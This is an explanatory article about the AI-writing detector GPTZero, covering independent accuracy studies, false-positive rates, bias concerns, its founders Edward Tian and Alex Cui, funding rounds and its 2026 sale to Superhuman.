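OpenAI's program looks worst in the table partly because OpenAI tested it on difficult texts and published the result. The table shows how much the false positive rate matters when most students are honest, but it doesn't show which program was better, because the rates come from different collections of text.

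Tian and OpenAI also disagreed about whether detectors would keep up with language models. Tian expected they would, because training a detector costs far less than the "millions and millions of dollars" that a large language model needs. OpenAI was unsure whether detection would have an advantage in the long run, since people can edit AI text to get past a classifier. Tian's argument about cost is sound but limited, because editing text costs a student even less than training a detector costs its developer.

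### Writers whose first language isn't English

In the Stanford study that warned of bias against second-language writers, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, traced the bias to the detectors' reliance on perplexity.

This result no longer applies to GPTZero, because the company dropped the perplexity method later that year. GPTZero says on its website that it repeatedly trains its current type of model to bring the false positive rate on English learners' writing down to 1%. At that rate, it would still wrongly flag ten of every 1,000 essays that learners wrote themselves. The company also cites Professor Chakrabarty's study of 187 novels by African and diaspora authors, in which GPTZero rated every book 0% AI. The finding is encouraging, but published novels, unlike learners' homework, have usually been through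 an editor.

### GPTZero's accuracy today

The most useful independent comparison is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago. It tested GPTZero, two other commercial detectors (Pangram and OriginalityAI) and an open-source program based on RoBERTa. The test used 1,992 passages of news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The AI passages came from four models that were new at the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

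Pangram did best, with almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. GPTZero and OriginalityAI came next, and Jabarian and Imas recommend GPTZero over OriginalityAI to anyone who mainly wants to avoid false positives. Neither was suitable for passages under 50 words, and both had trouble with text reworded by StealthGPT, a service for disguising AI writing. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. GPTZero also cost almost three times as much as Pangram per AI passage caught. The collection contained no student essays, so the results may not apply exactly in schools.

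GPTZero released version 5.0 in 2026 and claims much lower error rates for it. The company says this version wrongly flags less than 0.03% of human texts as AI-written, or about 1 in 4,000. For texts over 300 words, it claims a rate of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, which is a thousand times lower than the 2% Tian gave in January 2023.

Confirming a false positive rate as low as 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 human texts without a single false positive, because a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* human texts could still have a rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 1,992 human texts would show only that the rate was below about 0.15%.

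GPTZero pays people who find mistakes in its detector. On its bounty page, it offers $1,000 to the first person who finds at least 750 consecutive words from 2020 or earlier that version 5.0 rates as 75% AI or more. The cutoff date is before ChatGPT's release, which makes human authorship easier to prove. GPTZero also offers $100 for each accepted example of at least 300 published words. "Mixed" verdicts and trick passages, such as repeated phrases or machine translations, don't count.

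A bounty can turn up false positives, but it can't measure how common they are, because nobody counts the texts that people try without success. The rules also exclude most of the cases that matter in a classroom. The US Constitution, which GPTZero flagged in 2023, is old enough for the $1,000, but a student with a false positive on this week's essay can't claim that amount, and can claim the $100 only if someone has published the essay.

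## How did a student project become a company, and what did Alex Cui do?

Tian wrote the first version of GPTZero alone. Alex Cui, a high school friend who was doing machine learning research in Toronto, joined him within two weeks. They turned the app into a company, with Tian as chief executive and Cui as chief technology officer. It raised $13.5 million, was profitable by 2024, and had about 30 employees when Superhuman agreed to buy it in June 2026.

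### Tian keeps the app

Venture capitalists called Tian several times in the first weeks of January 2023, when he still had a thesis to finish. The Daily Princetonian reported that he decided to work on improving the software instead of selling it. Companies including Turnitin, which sells a plagiarism checker to schools and universities, approached him about working together. He told Castagnone that he would still keep a version free.

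That promise left room for a business. In the newsletter announcing GPTZeroX, the second version, GPTZero undertook to keep the website free for "individual teachers and educators", which did not cover school districts or companies. Shortly before, Edward Tian had written that he was in talks with school boards and with one of the world's largest student scholarship funds, which might have more than 300,000 applications to check. (The newsletter has "300,000K+", or 300 million, which is presumably a slip.)

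### The first team and GPTZeroX

GPTZeroX came out on 15 January, 13 days after the first version. Tian thanked four teammates by their first names: Alex, Yazan, Aryan and Izzy. Alex was Alex Cui, and Yazan was Yazan Mimi, whom Tian described to Toronto Life later that winter as the founding engineer. By then the team also had about seven researchers. Cui went to Caltech, although the Daily Princetonian wrote that Tian had recruited recent Princeton alumni he had worked with before. That may be true of some of the others.

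The new version, GPTZeroX, accepted longer texts, and teachers could upload several Word, PDF or plain text files at once. It now labeled a text as entirely human or, if the result was uncertain, highlighted the passages most likely to be AI-written and showed the probabilities.

The teachers Tian spoke to had asked for the highlighting because they wanted help starting a conversation with a student, which is hard to do with only a verdict on the whole essay. With a highlighted paragraph, a teacher can at least ask how the student came to write it. But GPTZero still relied on perplexity at that point, which is least reliable for short passages, so a highlighted sentence was weaker evidence than a score for the whole essay.

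For organizations, the team built an API, which lets other software send texts to the detector automatically. They had tested it at more than 100,000 requests an hour. The 2.2 million calls GPTZeroX received in a day average about 92,000 an hour, a little below that rate. The Daily Princetonian later dated the API's launch to February. Both dates could be right, because in January organizations had to email the team to try it.

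### Cui's background

Cui and Tian got to know each other through Model UN and science fairs at University of Toronto Schools, an independent secondary school. Cui then studied computer science at Caltech and, while an undergraduate, interned with Raquel Urtasun, a leading self-driving car researcher at the University of Toronto. She later supervised his master's thesis there, which included writing code for a self-driving truck made by Waabi, according to the University of Toronto's *Finding ChatGPT*.

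Cui had already worked on a project about trust in online text. In December 2017, he and three other students built a browser extension called Open Mind at a 36-hour programming contest at Yale. Eaton-Robb (2017) reported in *College students come up with plug-in to combat fake news* that the extension showed a warning screen when someone opened a known fake news site. It also analyzed the political slant of the articles a person read, charted whether they all leaned the same way, and suggested articles from the other side.

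Stefan Uddenberg, a Yale doctoral student on the team, doubted that an algorithm would be smart enough to tell fake news from real. He said in NPR's *Yale University Hackathon Takes Aim At Fake News* (2017) that the team wanted to train people to do it themselves. Cui also thought that just telling people whether something was fake wasn't a solution. The first GPTZero more or less just told people whether text was AI-generated, and the highlighting in GPTZeroX moved it a little closer to the Open Mind approach.

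Open Mind got a lot of attention. Cui appeared on *Fox & Friends* and presented the project to Senate staff and to Facebook's misinformation team, where he was an intern. The students planned to launch the extension early in 2018, but Cui told Lichtenberg that they "waited way too long to put out something" and that when they did, "it kind of fell over". He remembered thinking "Drop everything, launch something" when he saw GPTZero taking off five years later.

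This is Cui's own account, given after the company had succeeded, and people tend to find tidy lessons in their past. But he did join quickly, and was on the team by the time GPTZeroX came out, less than two weeks after Tian's tweet.

As chief technology officer, Cui oversaw the detector and new products such as plug-ins for Microsoft and Google software. He also co-wrote the company's 2026 technical report on its current classifier.

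### A PhD or a master's degree?

The company's May 2023 press release and GPTZero investor Tripp Jones of Uncork Capital say that Cui dropped out of a PhD to join GPTZero. The University of Toronto and Lichtenberg mention only a master's degree, and the university says he graduated in June 2023.

Cui both finished a master's in computer science and dropped out of a PhD at the same university, according to his GitHub profile. The order is less clear. According to the press release, he left the PhD shortly after GPTZero went viral in January 2023, months before he received the master's. He may have left a doctoral program early with a master's degree, which is common.

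Sources also disagree on the founding year. Uncork Capital's job board, *Outliers and outperformers wanted*, gives 2022. *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (Nichols, 2026) also gives 2022, although it puts the launch in January 2023. The earlier year might refer to Tian's research in fall 2022 or to the code he wrote over the holidays. January 2023 is better supported as the company's founding date. GPTZero uses that date, the University of Toronto says that Cui and Tian co-founded the company that month, and The Daily Princetonian reported that Tian started the company after releasing the app.

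### The first $3.5 million

Tian refused to sell the software, but he accepted money from investors. GPTZero raised $3.5 million over spring break in 2023 and announced the funding on 10 May. By then it had 1.2 million users. The main investors were the venture capital firms Uncork Capital and Neo. Jack Altman, the brother of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, also invested, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a company best known for an AI image generator. Tian was telling interviewers that GPTZero would move on to detecting AI-generated images and video.

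The announcement was mostly about journalism. GPTZero had shown its new browser extension, Origin, to Mark Thompson, a former chief executive of the *New York Times*, and Tom Glocer, a former chief executive of Reuters, and both had invested. The company wanted Origin to check facts in AI-generated text, verify its citations and find where else the text had appeared online. In *AI Detectives*, Jones wrote that Uncork invested because he thought schools, news organizations and almost any business that relied on written content would need detection. At the end of the post, he ran the post through GPTZero and revealed that he hadn't written it himself.

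Schools remained important to the business. In the month before the announcement, GPTZero had formed partnerships with more than 40 education technology organizations, partly to improve its accuracy on educational writing. It also had a dashboard for schools that wanted to monitor AI use and set policies. The journalism plans later produced some results. GPTZero developed a detector for "hallucinations" (false statements and made-up sources in AI text), and in January 2026 its investigators reported more than 100 hallucinated citations in accepted research papers.

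### Origin and writing replay

Origin was soon also meant to help students who hadn't used AI. It scanned text on most websites for signs of AI writing. In Google Docs, it could also replay a document's edit history and produce a report for the writer to share, according to GPTZero's listing in Google's extension store.

Tian told The Daily Princetonian in 2023 that detection is like a scan, in which an algorithm predicts whether AI wrote the text, while the report shows the actual writing process. If the scan wrongly flags an essay, repeating it will probably give the same result. An edit history showing three evenings of false starts and deleted sentences is separate evidence that a teacher can judge without understanding the detector.

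Replay has gaps too. A student can open ChatGPT on a phone and retype its essay into Google Docs. According to a GPTZero help page, the current report checks whether the typing pattern looks human. That should catch a program that imitates typing, but a student copying from a phone is a human typist. The lack of revisions would be more suspicious, though some people write a clean first draft. Honest students can also look guilty if they draft on paper or paste in their work from another program.

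The reports also leave students with more of the work of proving their innocence. GPTZero's free plan limits how many reports a user can make, so the company sells both the detector and part of the defense against its mistakes. Still, the edit history helps a student who is falsely accused.

### The teachers' union

In October 2023, GPTZero announced a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. The union's *AFT Partners with NewsGuard and GPTZero to Support Educators Navigating AI* presented it alongside an expanded deal with NewsGuard, which fights misinformation. Members would get priority access to new teaching tools. They could also get codes for students, colleagues and families to use GPTZero and NewsGuard for free, the union's president wrote in a column (Weingarten (2023), *AI is a) powerful, b) perilous or c) both*).

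Weingarten told CBS News in *American Federation of Teachers partners with AI identification platform, GPTZero* that ChatGPT could be an important supplement for educators if there were guardrails, especially on privacy and security. The deal gave GPTZero a way to reach more than a million union members without winning over school districts one at a time.

In an article celebrating Cui's success, the University of Toronto said it discouraged its faculty from using any AI detector and recommended traditional ways of assessing students' work.

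### Profit and another $10 million

On 13 June 2024, GPTZero (2024) announced that it had raised another $10 million. The venture capital firm Footwork led the round. Reach Capital, which invests in education companies, and Jack Altman's firm Alt Capital also invested, along with Uncork, Neo and the former heads of Reuters and the *New York Times*.

The company had 4 million users, four times as many as a year earlier, and had been profitable for several months, according to McKay in *GPTZero Raises $10 Million in Series A Funding for Responsible AI Adoption*. Its annual recurring revenue, the amount its subscriptions would bring in over a year at the current rate, had grown by 500% in six months. It had more than $13 million in the bank and had raised only $13.5 million in total, so its customers must have paid for nearly everything it had spent.

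Those customers had expanded beyond schools to include hiring managers, government procurement agencies, organizations that write grant applications, and companies that label training data for AI systems. The labeling companies have a reason to pay for detection because they don't want their workers to have a chatbot write or label the examples.

Keeping up with new language models was a continuing expense. Reach Capital's *Preserving What's Human* (2026) says that GPTZero usually added detection for a major new model within about two weeks of its release.

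### The sale to Superhuman

Superhuman announced on 23 June 2026 that it had agreed to buy GPTZero. The company had changed its name from Grammarly in late 2025, but the Grammarly writing assistant remained its best-known product. GPTZero's founders had met Alex Shevchenko, one of Grammarly's founders, in 2025, and he led them to Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra. GPTZero says its founders liked the idea of a larger company acting as a "trampoline" for a smaller one. Superhuman could also put the detector into email, which users had often asked for.

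Tian said in *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (Dina, 2026) that GPTZero had more than 19 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue at the time. That is about $1.50 a year per registered user, so most of them probably paid nothing. The revenue also works out to about $1 million for each of the 30 employees. By October the company had passed 20 million users.

The companies did not disclose the price. PitchBook, a financial data company, valued GPTZero at more than $88 million, but an unnamed source told Lichtenberg that the deal returned at least ten times the $13.5 million raised. If that means the price was ten times the amount raised, GPTZero sold for at least $135 million, or 4.5 times its annual revenue. If investors alone received that much, the total price was higher, because the founders presumably owned a large part of the company.

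Tian and Cui now lead a combined "authenticity" team at Superhuman. Cui is a director of engineering there and remains GPTZero's chief technology officer.

### Can a company sell both AI writing and AI detection?

Dina saw a "neat irony" in Superhuman's acquisition of GPTZero, since Superhuman's biggest product helps people write with AI. Washenko (2026), in *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero*, called it an "odd-seeming move" for a company with an AI writing assistant. Nichols pointed out that Superhuman was also facing a class-action lawsuit over a feature that based editing suggestions on well-known writers and academics without their consent.

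Superhuman replied that the two products serve the same need, since readers want to know where a text came from and writers want to show that their work is their own. Superhuman already had an AI detector in Grammarly, as well as Authorship, a tool similar to GPTZero's replay that records how a document is written. GPTZero told its users that nothing would change for them.

In a second post, Superhuman argued that two detectors are better than one because they learn from different data. How much that helps depends on how the company combines them. Suppose each detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and their mistakes are independent. If Superhuman flags only texts that both detectors flag, false positives fall to 0.01%, but detection falls to 81%. If it flags texts that either detector flags, detection rises to 99%, but false positives rise to about 2%. In practice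 the gains would be smaller, because a plain writing style can cause both detectors to err at once.

Superhuman still has a conflict of interest because it earns money when people use AI to improve their writing, and it would lose some of those customers if GPTZero flagged their essays. GPTZero already has a label for human text polished by AI, and how strictly it applies that label now affects its owner's main product. There is no evidence that Superhuman has interfered. But when Footwork invested in 2024, its partner Nikhil Basu Trivedi praised GPTZero for building "an independent layer" to measure authentic content, and the sale ended that independence. Outside researchers could check for favoritism by having Grammarly and rival assistants polish the same essays and comparing GPTZero's results.
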